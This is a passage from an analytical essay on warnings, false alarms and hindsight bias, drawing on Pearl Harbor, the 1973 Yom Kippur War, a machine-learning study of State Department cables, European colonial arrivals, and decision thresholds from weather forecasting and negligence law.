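Hawaii had also had a false alarm in June 1940, when the War Department ordered the army there to prepare for a raid from across the Pacific. The troops stayed on alert for weeks, but no raid came. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, and SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes his verdict that Pearl Harbor was "a supremely ordinary blunder". If he is right, a government can miss an attack without being stupid or corrupt. But noise alone does not excuse anyone, since it precedes every surprise, including those that a careful government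 would have avoided.

Warning involves deciding when to raise the alarm as well as sorting evidence, which is the main focus of *Pearl Harbor*. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later mathematical analysis, considers an analyst who has seen some signs of an attack and must either alert her superior now or wait to learn more. Her choice depends on how probable an attack was to begin with, whether the signs are independent, and how fast the crisis is moving. Waiting reduces false alarms but leaves less time before the last date when a warning would be useful.

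### Did false alarms dull Israel's response in 1973?

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. According to *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Bar-Joseph, 2009), reservists made up about 80 percent of Israel's ground forces, and the army counted on at least 48 hours' warning to mobilize them. A definite warning arrived ten hours before the fighting began, and mobilization started about five hours after the warning.

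Earlier alarms are one common explanation for the delay. The CIA historian Penney (2012) writes in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had "cried wolf" many times in the previous two years. Sadat had announced that 1971 would be the year of decisions, but no decision came that year. In May 1973 negotiations seemed to have averted an Egyptian attack. The troop movements near the Suez Canal and the Golan Heights that autumn looked like the exercises of earlier years.

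American analysts recognized this difficulty at the time. They wrote in a May 1973 intelligence estimate that Sadat's threats were consistent both with preparing to fight and with trying to prompt diplomacy. The threats therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one. The evidence was much better by late September. A CIA report of September 29 described a Syrian plan to assault the Golan Heights with at least four divisions and noted that brigade commanders already had their orders. Yet on October 4 the American intelligence agencies still judged major hostilities unlikely.

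Israel mobilized some of its reserves in April and May 1973. According to one account, it did so because war seemed close, and this false alarm made its leaders reluctant to mobilize again in the autumn. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects that explanation of the spring mobilization. Minutes of government and general staff meetings from that spring indicate that Israel's leaders did not expect war imminently and called up the reservists for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, the mobilization was not a false alarm and could hardly have made anyone distrust later warnings. The government did order the army to prepare for a war at the end of the summer, roughly when war came, but that order went unheeded in the autumn.

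JNS's *Golda Meir, the civilian who exposed Israel's lack of preparedness* gives a different account of the spring. In April, Israeli intelligence correctly predicted that there would be no war, despite the signs on the ground. In this account, that success led military intelligence to dismiss similar signs in September as false alarms. JNS adds that Egypt and Syria had intended to attack in the spring and held back because of Soviet pressure, not fear of Israel's army, which would mean the April prediction was right for the wrong reason.

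That possibility complicates any count of false alarms. A warning of a real danger can look like a false alarm afterwards if it led someone to prevent the harm, or if the attacker changed his mind. Many Israelis long believed that the spring mobilization had deterred an attack. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* disputes this too, drawing partly on Egyptian memoirs about the preparations for war.

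Other explanations of October 1973 give false alarms a smaller role. Bar-Joseph blames military intelligence's fixed belief that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases and missiles to deter Israeli raids. Egypt had neither, so the analysts rated war improbable until the day before it started. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, puts more of the blame on the politicians. An election was three weeks away, and they thought acting on the signs would do more harm than waiting, partly because they expected the army to repel an invasion easily.

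King Hussein of Jordan's warning is a useful test of the false-alarm explanation. On September 25 he secretly flew to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Brookings' *Enigma* notes that he had also met Israeli officials in May and August without raising an alarm. Israel therefore had no earlier false alarms from him as a reason to doubt this warning, but it still did not mobilize in response. Sadat's empty threats probably made his later ones less informative, especially to foreign analysts. The evidence that an expensive mobilization made Israel less responsive is much weaker.

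In December 1973 American reviewers concluded that the intelligence had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" and that the analysts had been obviously wrong. They also wrote that what seemed clear afterwards "did not, could not, seem so clear then". Both judgments can be true if the evidence justified more concern than the analysts showed but less certainty than their critics later felt.

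### Two million cables

Wohlstetter worked mainly from the records of official inquiries, whose staff had already gathered what seemed relevant. Measuring how well people pick out what matters requires the irrelevant documents too. In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) used 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and the State Department exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Most concerned routine business such as officials' travel. Decades later, government historians selected 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09 percent, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of American foreign policy.

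The researchers wanted to compare the historians' choices with what the diplomats had thought important. The diplomats had not rated their cables directly, but they had marked them for secrecy, urgency and handling. The word "Cherokee", for instance, meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or secretary of state. Two historians who knew the period assigned a weight to each of 22 such marks, and the researchers added up the weights to give each cable a score, which is an informed guess at how important the diplomats thought it was.

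Two numbers describe how well a score picks out the selected cables. Precision is the share of flagged cables that the historians selected. Recall is the share of selected cables that the score flagged. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low, so nobody can get a good F1 by flagging everything or by flagging a single sure case. The table shows the best F1 from the diplomats' marks as Risi and colleagues added more ordinary cables. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the F1 for flagging every cable.

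| Ordinary cables for each selected one | F1 of the diplomats' marks | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1,132 (all the cables) | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The diplomats' judgment was the same in every row, and only the number of ordinary cables changed. Suppose a mark appears on 80 percent of the important cables and 10 percent of the ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, about 89 percent of the marked cables are important. With 1,132 ordinary cables for each important one, the figure is 0.7 percent, by the same arithmetic as in the smoke detector example.

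It also explains why warnings look clear in history books. A historian who quotes two reports that predicted a conquest and two that did not gives readers a balanced sample, like the one in the first row, but the ruler received a mix of reports closer to the one in the last row.

Still, the diplomats had some idea of what mattered. Eight of the ten cables with the highest scores concerned the most important events of the period, such as the Iranian revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. Even in the full collection, using their marks worked more than twenty times better than flagging everything. But the cables with the highest scores were only about four percentage points more likely to be selected than those with the lowest.

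### The ideal chronicler

In 1965, the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened up to the present and can analyse it without limit. He argued that even this chronicler could not know what future historians will find significant, because that depends on events that have not happened yet. On July 14, 1789, the chronicler would know every detail of the storming of the Bastille. To see why historians would care about it, the chronicler would also have to predict the rest of the French Revolution and how it changed ideas of sovereignty.

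Risi and colleagues built a rough version of the chronicler with machine learning. Their program combined thousands of features of each cable, including 500 topics extracted from the text. They trained it on the cables of 1973 to 1978 to recognize the kinds that the historians had chosen, then tested whether it could pick out the chosen cables of 1979. The table compares its choices with those based on the diplomats' marks.

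| Cables from 1979 | Diplomats' marks | Machine-learning program |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and selected by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged but not selected (false positives) | 753 | 173 |
| Selected but not flagged (false negatives) | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10% | 16% |

The program's F1 was 0.14, about four times the marks' score on the same cables, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. Many of the marks' false alarms were secret or urgent cables about matters that soon lost their importance, such as sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The historian Matthew Connelly, who worked on the study, told Scientific American ("Automating History's First Draft", 2019) that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present" in such errors.

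The program picked out some cables that the diplomats' marks did not. It ranked one reporting that Saddam Hussein was firmly in charge of Iraq among the top 0.03 percent, though the diplomats had marked it neither urgent nor restricted. But among the cables that historians selected, one about the State Department's policy of not hiring gay people received almost the lowest score. The diplomats had filed it as an unclassified administrative matter. Historians selected it because gay rights later became an important subject, which nothing in the text could have shown in advance.

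The researchers read the program's 173 false positives and found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as correctly chosen cables. These may not be errors, since the historians may have wanted only one example of each subject. Allowing for this would raise the F1 to 0.24. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who did not take part in the study, pointed out that selection depended on the subjective judgment of a few historians. The program also represented a cable's content as a mixture of topics, a crude method by later standards. A modern language model might do better, so the score is not an upper limit on performance. Danto's argument does not depend on the score, because even a perfect reader in 1979 would not have known what came next.

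The study is still only indirect evidence about conquests, because historical significance is not the same as danger. Danger is the probability and size of a harm, given conditions at the time, such as how many ships a rival has. Later people judge significance, and their judgments change with their interests. The cable on hiring gay people, for example, contained no warning of danger, while a grave danger that a government quietly removes may leave little trace in the history books. A ruler can also combine a hundred mediocre reports and conclude that the coast has become unsafe, without picking out the few that historians will quote. The figures therefore probably exaggerate how hard it is to recognize a threat, although they show how quickly a rare important report can get lost among ordinary ones.

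### Two selection errors

The same problem arises with whole societies. In an invented example, newcomers visit 100 societies and displace 20 of them. A historian studies those 20 and finds that 16 of their rulers had ignored a warning. She then studies the 80 societies that survived and finds that 64 of their rulers had ignored one too. The rate is 80 percent in both groups, so ignoring a warning has a likelihood ratio of one and does not help her explain why societies fell. If only 16 of the 80 surviving societies' rulers had ignored a warning, the ratio would be four, and she would have evidence for the charge.

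Studying only displaced societies leaves out the societies that were not displaced. This error is easy to make because conquests produce chronicles, lawsuits and monuments, while a landing that did not lead to conquest may leave only a few lines in a ship's log.

The other error is to remember only the warnings that came true. If 50 advisers each warn of a different disaster and one disaster happens, later generations will quote one adviser and forget the other 49. David Malo's letter and the speech that Lion Gardiner attributed to Miantonomi are well known partly because of what happened afterwards. To judge how much attention such warnings deserved, a historian would also need to consider the warnings about neighbours who never attacked.

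An intelligence office in the US State Department forecast Israel's 1973 war. That May, it put the chance of war by autumn at "better than even", in a memorandum that the National Security Archive later published. The office also understood that Sadat would be fighting to draw the great powers into negotiations. One good forecast, however impressive, does not show that the office was generally reliable. Its superiors had reason to be sceptical if it had also predicted war in 1971 and 1972, and much less reason if most of its forecasts had been right.

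### Newcomers who left

The table lists seven foreign arrivals or colonial ventures that ended without immediately displacing the people already there. The last column gives the approximate date when Europeans took control of the area or its government.

| Arrival | How it ended | When Europeans later took control |
|---|---|---|
| Norse in Newfoundland (part of their Vinland), about 1021 | They abandoned their small base | 18th century, about 700 years later |
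| Grijalva on the Gulf coast of Mexico, 1518 | He explored, traded and sailed back to Cuba | 1521, 3 years later |
| Spanish Jesuits at Ajacán, in Virginia, 1570–71 | Local people killed the missionaries | 1646, about 75 years later |
| English at Roanoke, in North Carolina, 1585–90 | One group went home and another disappeared | Early 18th century, over 100 years later |
| English at the Popham colony, in Maine, 1607–08 | The colonists left after one winter | About 1760, 150 years later |
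| East India Company's war with the Mughal empire, 1686–90 | The Company lost, asked for pardon and paid a fine | 1765 in Bengal, 75 years later |
| Dutch on Taiwan, 1624–62 | The Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong expelled them | Never |

Whether these arrivals count as threats depends on the period considered. Europeans had taken control in one of the seven cases within ten years, three within a century, five within two centuries, and all but Taiwan within eight centuries. A warning with no time limit is almost impossible to prove false, but a short limit can make a warning false even when the danger is real. The Qianlong emperor feared a British attack in 1793, but Britain did not go to war with China until 1839.

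A ruler could not have used these fractions as a base rate, because the seven cases were selected for having a failed first attempt. The list leaves out arrivals such as that of Columbus on Hispaniola, where conquest followed quickly. A proper reference class would include every known landing. The later conqueror was also not always the power that had left. Spain gave up at Ajacán, and the English later defeated the Powhatan peoples of the same region.

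Taiwan's place in the count depends on whose control is considered. Zheng Chenggong saw the war of 1661 and 1662 as removing a foreign power, the Dutch. But the Chinese newcomers who replaced them went on to settle much of the Indigenous peoples' land, so Taiwan belongs with the societies that fell if the count is based on Indigenous control.

Moctezuma could not have compiled such a table. If he knew of the expeditions of 1517 and 1518, the record available to him in early 1519 consisted of two visits and two departures. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for small samples, estimates the probability of an outcome that has occurred *k* times in *n* trials as

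(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

With no conquests in two visits, the formula gives a one in four chance that the next visitors would stay. It ignores everything else he knew, such as the fighting on the coast, and two cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. Still, the record gave him some reason to expect another departure, but not to feel safe. Grijalva's departure was a poor sign of safety because he took back news of gold that encouraged the next expedition.

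After the colonies at Ajacán, Roanoke and Popham failed, decades passed before Europeans controlled those areas. A Mexica victory might also have postponed the conquest, but probably for less time, because Mexico had gold and large cities and lay close to Spain's bases in the Caribbean.

### Reading European dominance backwards

People who know that Europeans ruled most of the world by 1900 tend to see every earlier fort and trading post as the start of that dominance. The political scientist J. C. Sharman criticized this habit in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), arguing that from about 1500 until well into the eighteenth century, Europeans had no general military superiority over the major powers of Asia and Africa. They survived there largely by deferring to local rulers. Their conquests in the Americas depended heavily on disease and Indigenous allies.

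The Mughal case fits his argument well. In 1690 the East India Company had just lost a war and was begging the emperor Aurangzeb for permission to trade again. A Mughal minister who considered the Company a nuisance and worried more about rebels in the south was judging sensibly on the evidence he had. The Company began to rule Bengal 75 years later, after the empire had fragmented, and the Company's defeat in 1690 had not made that likely.

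Historians who believe in a European "military revolution", such as Geoffrey Parker and Tonio Andrade, give more weight to warships and to fortresses that could withstand artillery. In *Lost Colony* (2011), his history of the war for Taiwan, Andrade found that the Dutch had an advantage in both. A small Dutch garrison held its main fort for nine months against Zheng Chenggong's far larger army, although that army adapted and won. The English East India Company could seize Mughal ships even while it was losing on land. An adviser who watched European ships as well as European armies might therefore have found reason for concern earlier.

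Sharman's argument is strongest for the Asian empires and weaker for Mexico, where the Spaniards and their allies destroyed the leading power within three years of landing. Allies and smallpox explain much of that outcome, but it was still a defeat. Hindsight could also bias the argument in the other direction, because Sharman was writing when China was again a great power, which makes European dominance look more like a temporary exception than it did in 1900.

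### When false alarms are an excuse

People who have ignored a good warning often claim that there were too many bad ones. The claim needs evidence, as a study for the European Environment Agency shows. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which governments had supposedly regulated a health or environmental risk that did not exist. They found 88 alleged cases. After checking each one against scientific reviews, they accepted only four:

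- the American decision in 1971 to plant extra corn in case a crop disease, southern corn leaf blight, returned;
- the American requirement in 1977 for warning labels on the sweetener saccharin;
- the American programme in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu;
- the reluctance of American regulators to allow the irradiation of food.

About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. Critics had dismissed acid rain as harmless to American forests, for example, but it had damaged sensitive ones in the eastern mountains. For another third, the evidence was still uncertain. The rest included alarms that no government had acted on, cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks, and cases where reducing one risk would have increased another.

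Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures support a narrower claim, that critics of regulation often call an alarm false without good evidence. The 88 cases came mostly from a few books and articles by such critics. They are not a sample of all warnings, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings fail. If a third of the cases were real, real alarms outnumber false ones by about seven to one among the settled cases. That ratio applies only to alarms that critics had singled out and that governments had acted on.

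The study's definition also lowers its count of false alarms. A case counted only if regulators had acted and scientists later had high confidence (at least 67 percent) that the suspected risk was absent. The scare that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism did not qualify, because no government restricted the vaccine. But many parents had acted on it, and for someone deciding whether to believe the next warning, it was a false alarm. Proof of safety is also rare. The international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

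Even a genuine false alarm can follow from a reasonable decision. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, and scientists believed that no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic following. President Ford's government committed $135 million to vaccines. About 40 million people were vaccinated and some died as a result, but the epidemic never came. The alarm was understandable given the 1918 pandemic, but officials can be criticised more strongly for hardly discussing one adviser's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic.

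Earlier false alarms are the most convincing excuse for ignoring a true one when they came from the same source or looked just like it. Sadat's repeated threats meet this condition, but King Hussein's warning does not. Hansen and Tickner add that some companies have deliberately spread doubt about the hazards of their products, so anyone judging the excuse should also ask who benefited from calling the earlier alarms false.

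False alarms do not always prevent people from acting. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* describes how Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines on October 5, 1973, even though the head of military intelligence considered war extremely unlikely. These precautions were inadequate, partly because Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, overestimated how well the regular army could hold out until the reserves arrived.

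## Setting a standard the actors could have met

On October 5, 1973, Israel's leaders could put the regular army on alert, which was a modest burden, or call up the reserves, which was a heavy one. Anyone judging whether they should have done more has to ask how probable war looked, how burdensome each step would have been, how much it would have helped, and whether there was still time for it. The same questions apply to a society that faced newcomers, and the question about time comes first.

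### The latest useful date

A society recognized a threat too late if it did so after the last date on which recognition could have helped. This charge holds only if some sign of the danger reached the people in power before that date and they believed it only afterwards. If every response open to them would have failed however early they began, no such date exists, and the charge fails even if they were slow to recognize the danger. Their slowness may still have been a fault, but it did not cause their society's displacement.

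How early a threat had to be recognized depends on the planned response. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which models the US Navy's choices before Pearl Harbor, gives each response a minimum lead time and treats any later warning as a miss. It assumes that commanders needed two days' notice of an attack on Oahu but seven days' notice of one on Singapore or Borneo. By the same reasoning, Israel had to start mobilizing by October 4 to be fully mobilized before the 1973 attack, because the army counted on 48 hours. The warning that came ten hours before the attack left time to start mobilizing but not to finish.

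Conquests have no such timetable, so a historian has to argue for the date with a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The historian asks whether any response open to the people in power would probably have changed the outcome if they had come to believe in the danger on a certain day, with everything else the same. The historian then repeats the question for later days until the answer is no.

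The change imagined in a counterfactual should be small. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, calls this the minimal-rewrite rule. A large change brings so many others with it that nobody can trace its effects. The best candidates are things that could easily have happened, such as the failure of the plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Imagining that one envoy reported more accurately might help us judge whether the Mexica could have recognized the threat sooner, but giving them steel and horses would not.

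A change of that size was possible in Atahuallpa's case. If the envoy who found the Spaniards disorganized had instead watched their cavalry practice, he might have advised caution, and Atahuallpa could have stayed with his army outside the town. Atahuallpa could therefore probably have avoided capture as late as November 16, 1532, the day he entered the square at Cajamarca.

Moctezuma's case is harder because historians disagree about which options a counterfactual may use. One counterfactual has him attack the Spaniards in force on the road in the autumn of 1519. Niall Ferguson accepts only options that people at the time considered and wrote down, a rule that Levy finds too strict because records get lost. Paul Schroeder would also include options that people overlooked. Levy asks why they overlooked them. If a message went astray, having it arrive is a small change. If leaders thought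 that an option would fail or do more harm than good, making them choose it means changing their beliefs or their circumstances too. If López de Gómara was right that Moctezuma feared an uprising, the counterfactual would have to make his subjects less likely to rebel rather than give him better information.

The response must also have been possible in that society. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, considers the claim that prompt public health measures could have saved many Europeans from the Black Death in the fourteenth century. Towns would have needed both the knowledge that human action could slow the disease and the power to stop trade over the objections of rich merchants. Lebow thinks both conditions are unrealistic, since Europeans did not impose large-scale quarantines against plague until the eighteenth century. Saying that a town should have closed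 its gates in 1348 therefore does not identify a latest useful date.

A counterfactual becomes less likely with each step it requires. If a timely warning leads to survival only through five further steps, each with an even chance, the probability of the whole sequence is about 3 percent. Lebow adds that this does not make the real outcome inevitable, because other sequences may also have led away from it. The historian should therefore ask whether earlier recognition would have opened any likely route to survival, rather than rely on one detailed story.

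Even if one event is averted, a later one can lead to the same outcome. Many accounts treat a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 as a cause of escalation in Vietnam. Levy quotes McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, who replied that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. The same may have been true of Spanish expeditions. Had Atahuallpa escaped the trap, another captain could have landed with more men, so the last date on which he could have avoided capture is not necessarily the last date on which he could have saved his empire.

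The last date on which the Mexica could have prevented defeat also depends on which outcome is meant. They may have been able to prevent defeat by Cortés as late as June 30, 1520, when they killed hundreds of Spaniards fleeing the city and might have killed the rest. They had plainly recognized the danger by then, so they were not too late. If Townsend is right that conquest by Europeans in general was bound to come, there may have been no date on which they could have prevented it. To show that the Mexica recognized the threat too late, a historian needs a date before the Spaniards entered the capital in November 1519, after which defeat was practically certain. Cortés's near-destruction seven months later is strong evidence that there was no such date.

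### The alarm threshold

Suppose that there was still time. Let *p* be the probability of harm on the evidence then available, *L* the loss if the harm comes, *C* the cost of a response, and *e* the chance that the response averts the harm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Responding costs *C* for certain, and the harm still comes with probability *p*(1 − *e*). Responding is therefore cheaper when

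*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side is the alarm threshold. Weather forecasters have long used a simpler version, *C*/*L*, which assumes that protection always works. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a forecasting model, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies it to decisions about when to protect roads against ice. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (Judd, 2015) gives a more general rule that allows for losses that continue despite the response, and the formula with *e* is a special case of that rule.

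As a danger gets closer, responses usually become less likely to work, so *e* falls and the threshold rises. Once *eL* is smaller than *C*, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, and the response is not worth making even for someone who is certain of the danger. When this is true of every available response, the latest useful date has passed.

In an invented example, strangers land on a coast and ask how many soldiers the king has. About 5 percent of such groups are dangerous. Dangerous groups ask this question 80 percent of the time, and harmless groups ask it 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 groups, four of the five dangerous ones and 19 of the 95 harmless ones will ask it. When the king hears the question, the probability that the group is dangerous is therefore 4 in 23, or about 17 percent.

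The kingdom would lose 100 units if it were conquered. Going to war with the strangers loses it 10 units and averts conquest half the time, so the threshold for war is 10 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 20 percent. Basic preparation, such as storing food and repairing walls, takes 1 unit and averts conquest one time in ten, so the threshold for preparing is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 100), or 10 percent. At 17 percent, the king should prepare but not fight. If he fought all 23 groups that asked about his soldiers, the kingdom would lose 230 units to avert expected losses of 200, and 19 of his wars would be against harmless people.

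Suppose that these strangers were dangerous, and the king prepared, did not fight, and lost his kingdom. If knowing the outcome nearly doubles the odds a historian gives, as it did on average for Fischhoff's students, the historian puts the earlier danger at about 29 percent. That is above the threshold for war, so the historian condemns the king for failing to fight, although he chose correctly on the evidence he had. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, makes the general point that even a modest hindsight effect can reverse a substantial share of decisions when each depends on a threshold. If the king had not prepared, the historian could fairly criticize him after correcting for hindsight, because the 17 percent danger was well above the 10 percent threshold for preparing.

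The thresholds so far compare each response with doing nothing. A king who can prepare should go to war only if war is also better than preparing. War costs 9 units more and averts conquest in 40 more cases out of 100, so the probability of danger must exceed 9 ÷ (0.4 × 100), or 22.5 percent. Critics who say a ruler should have fought often compare war with imagined passivity rather than with the more limited measures he was actually taking.

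### How fragile the verdict is

The table doubles or halves one input at a time. The last column gives the response with the largest expected benefit after its cost.

| Change to the example | Probability of danger | Threshold for war | Threshold for preparation | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 20% | 10% | Preparation |
| 10% of arrivals are dangerous | 30.8% | 20% | 10% | War |
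| 2.5% of arrivals are dangerous | 9.3% | 20% | 10% | Neither |
| 10% of harmless strangers ask the question | 29.6% | 20% | 10% | War |
| 40% of harmless strangers ask the question | 9.5% | 20% | 10% | Neither |
| Conquest costs 200 units | 17.4% | 10% | 5% | War |
| Conquest costs 50 units | 17.4% | 40% | 20% | Neither |

Each of these changes reverses the advice, and no historian knows any of the numbers for a real conquest to within a factor of two. Judging whether a ruler should have gone to war therefore requires more precision than the sources can provide.

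Small precautions can be justified despite the uncertainty. Suppose that posting a lookout means a loss of 0.1 units and has a 5 percent chance of averting conquest. Posting one is then justified if the probability of danger is above 2 percent, or above 4 percent if conquest means a loss of only 50 units. The probability is above 4 percent in every row. If a king posted no lookouts, a judge can therefore criticize him without settling the other numbers. Fair criticism of past rulers will mostly concern small precautions they failed to take.

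Hindsight can distort estimates of the loss as well as the probability. The conquest of Mexico brought epidemics that killed a large part of the population, but those deaths don't belong in *L*, because nobody in Moctezuma's council could have known about smallpox. To a Mexica noble in 1519, defeat probably meant paying tribute to a new overlord, as the Mexica had forced many other peoples to do. That loss was serious but much smaller, so the probability threshold for responding was higher than it looks now. Tlaxcalans, as enemies of the Mexica, had no reason to count the fall of Tenochtitlan as a loss.

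### What the courts ask

Courts regularly judge precautions after an accident has happened. In most negligence cases, they consider whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. They take into account what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, but nothing that anyone learned later. Applying this test to Peru means comparing the Incas' precautions with those that a reasonable Inca would have taken in 1532, having never heard of Mexico.

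We can sometimes test what competent people would have concluded. Gordon heard from former members of the Israeli Intelligence Corps about a training exercise in which cadets estimate the likelihood of an attack from lightly disguised versions of the reports available before October 1973. Year after year, the cadets fail to predict the war, although the lessons of the 1973 failure are a famous part of Israeli history. This is an anecdote without figures, and it doesn't show whether the cadets' estimates would have justified precautions. A cadet who puts the chance of war at 30 percent has not predicted a war, but that chance could still be high enough to justify calling up the reserves.

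In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in a case about a runaway barge. If *P* is the probability of an injury, *L* its size and *B* the burden of taking precautions, a defendant who took none is liable when *B* is less than *PL*. This is the alarm threshold for a precaution that always works. If the precaution works only some of the time, *L* should include only the part of the loss it would have prevented.

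Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people apply this formula the same way before and after an accident. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour tape, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The river usually froze in winter, so the bridge needed no operator for traffic then, but ice or debris could jam under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. The students were therefore told that an operator was a reasonable precaution only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

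One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, where they learned that the city had hired nobody, a barge had lodged under the bridge in the first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. At the hearing, 24 percent of the students wanted to hire the operator, while 57 percent of those at the trial found the city liable for not having hired one. In one version of the trial, the judge reminded the students that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of ways in which events could have gone differently. These instructions had no visible effect, as 56 percent of the students who heard them found the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who didn't.

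A small change in estimated probability seems to have produced this large change in verdicts. Kamin and Rachlinski report average estimates separately for students who did and did not want the precaution. Combining them gives an average estimated flood risk of about 9 percent at the hearing and 13 percent at the trial. Those averages fall on either side of the 10 percent threshold, so a shift of four points could more than double the share of adverse verdicts. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that the students may also have chosen a verdict first and then a number to match it.

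The experiment shows that the two groups judged differently, but not which was right. People may underestimate dangers that have not happened yet, as Kamin and Rachlinski point out, in which case the planners were too complacent. The setting was also simpler than a real trial, since the students did not deliberate and heard nothing about the burden of proof. The judge's advice may have failed because students only had to imagine other outcomes, while more successful methods had people write down reasons for them. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports more promising results from another instruction for jurors.

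Lawyers have not settled whether juries should ignore outcomes altogether. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues, much as Hedden did with his derailed train, that an outcome can be evidence of how probable it was beforehand. It also argues that courts handle such evidence inconsistently.

American company law avoids much of the problem by limiting what judges may review. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a company's directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, judges will not second-guess the decision, even if it ended in disaster. The protection depends on how the directors decided. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company at a price well above what its shares had been trading for.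 The Supreme Court of Delaware still found them grossly negligent, because they had made the decision at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement.

The business judgment rule suits a choice such as Moctezuma's better than Hand's formula does. Nobody can say whether *p* exceeded *C*/(*eL*) in November 1519, but historians can judge to some extent whether he gathered information and took it seriously. The analogy is limited because courts defer to directors partly to encourage them to take risks, and shareholders can spread their risk over many companies, while the people of Tenochtitlan had only one city. The rule therefore gives historians a reason to be modest about their own judgment, but it doesn't prove that a well-informed ruler chose well.

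### Threats without precedent

A ruler who meets an unprecedented threat has no obvious base rate. Moctezuma could have counted visits by foreign ships, armed embassies or wars with unfamiliar peoples, and his choice of reference class might have determined his conclusion. After two groups of visitors had come and left, Laplace's rule gave a one in four chance that the next would stay. If the king in the invented example had started from that figure instead of 5 percent, the strangers' question would have raised the probability of danger to 57 percent, and war would have seemed overdue. Historians also choose reference classes, but they already know the outcome. Lebow cites a study of American writing on Iran, which found that supposed base rates for another country's motives often came from ideology rather than evidence.

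Judd illustrates the difficulty with an urn of red and black balls. Someone who knows the proportions can state the chance of drawing a red one. Someone who has seen only a few draws has to estimate the proportions and allow for error. If the balls may not have been properly mixed, earlier draws may also be a poor guide to later ones. Moctezuma was in something like this last position. Judd argues that errors in a forecaster's model often make improbable events seem less likely than they are, so a danger should not be treated as negligible just because it lacks a base rate.

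The threshold can still be useful without a precise probability. A judge can calculate it and then ask whether a sensible person at the time could have believed the danger was below it. The threshold for posting a lookout was 2 percent, so a king who posted none would have needed good grounds for thinking the strangers almost certainly harmless. The threshold for going to war was 20 percent, and sensible people could have disagreed about whether the danger was that high. The lack of precedent therefore does much more to weaken the case against a ruler who did not fight than the case against one who did not keep watch.

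### Losses without limit

As the possible loss *L* grows, *C*/(*eL*) shrinks towards zero, so the formula seems to justify war on a very faint suspicion.

For example, *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies a warning model to the attack on Pearl Harbor. On November 26, 1941, American listeners picked up the last signals they attributed to Japan's aircraft carriers. The model treats the silence that followed as evidence, since carriers would be more likely to keep quiet in some places than in others. It recommends an alert at Oahu on December 2, five days before the attack, even though the estimated probability of an attack there was still too small to show up on a graph and far lower than the estimate for Manila Bay.

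The model's case for an alert depends on how much worse it assumes a surprise attack would be than an alert. It treats an attack on Oahu as 100,000 times as bad, so the navy could have ordered an alert every day for more than 270 years before the alerts did as much harm as one attack. Officers at the time worried that sending the fleet to sea would disrupt its training, but no document records how they weighed that against an attack. The modellers chose the figures from their own sense of history and acknowledge that they have almost no evidence that American commanders shared them. Because the modellers also knew what had happened at Pearl Harbor, hindsight could have affected these figures even if the probability of an attack had been corrected for it.

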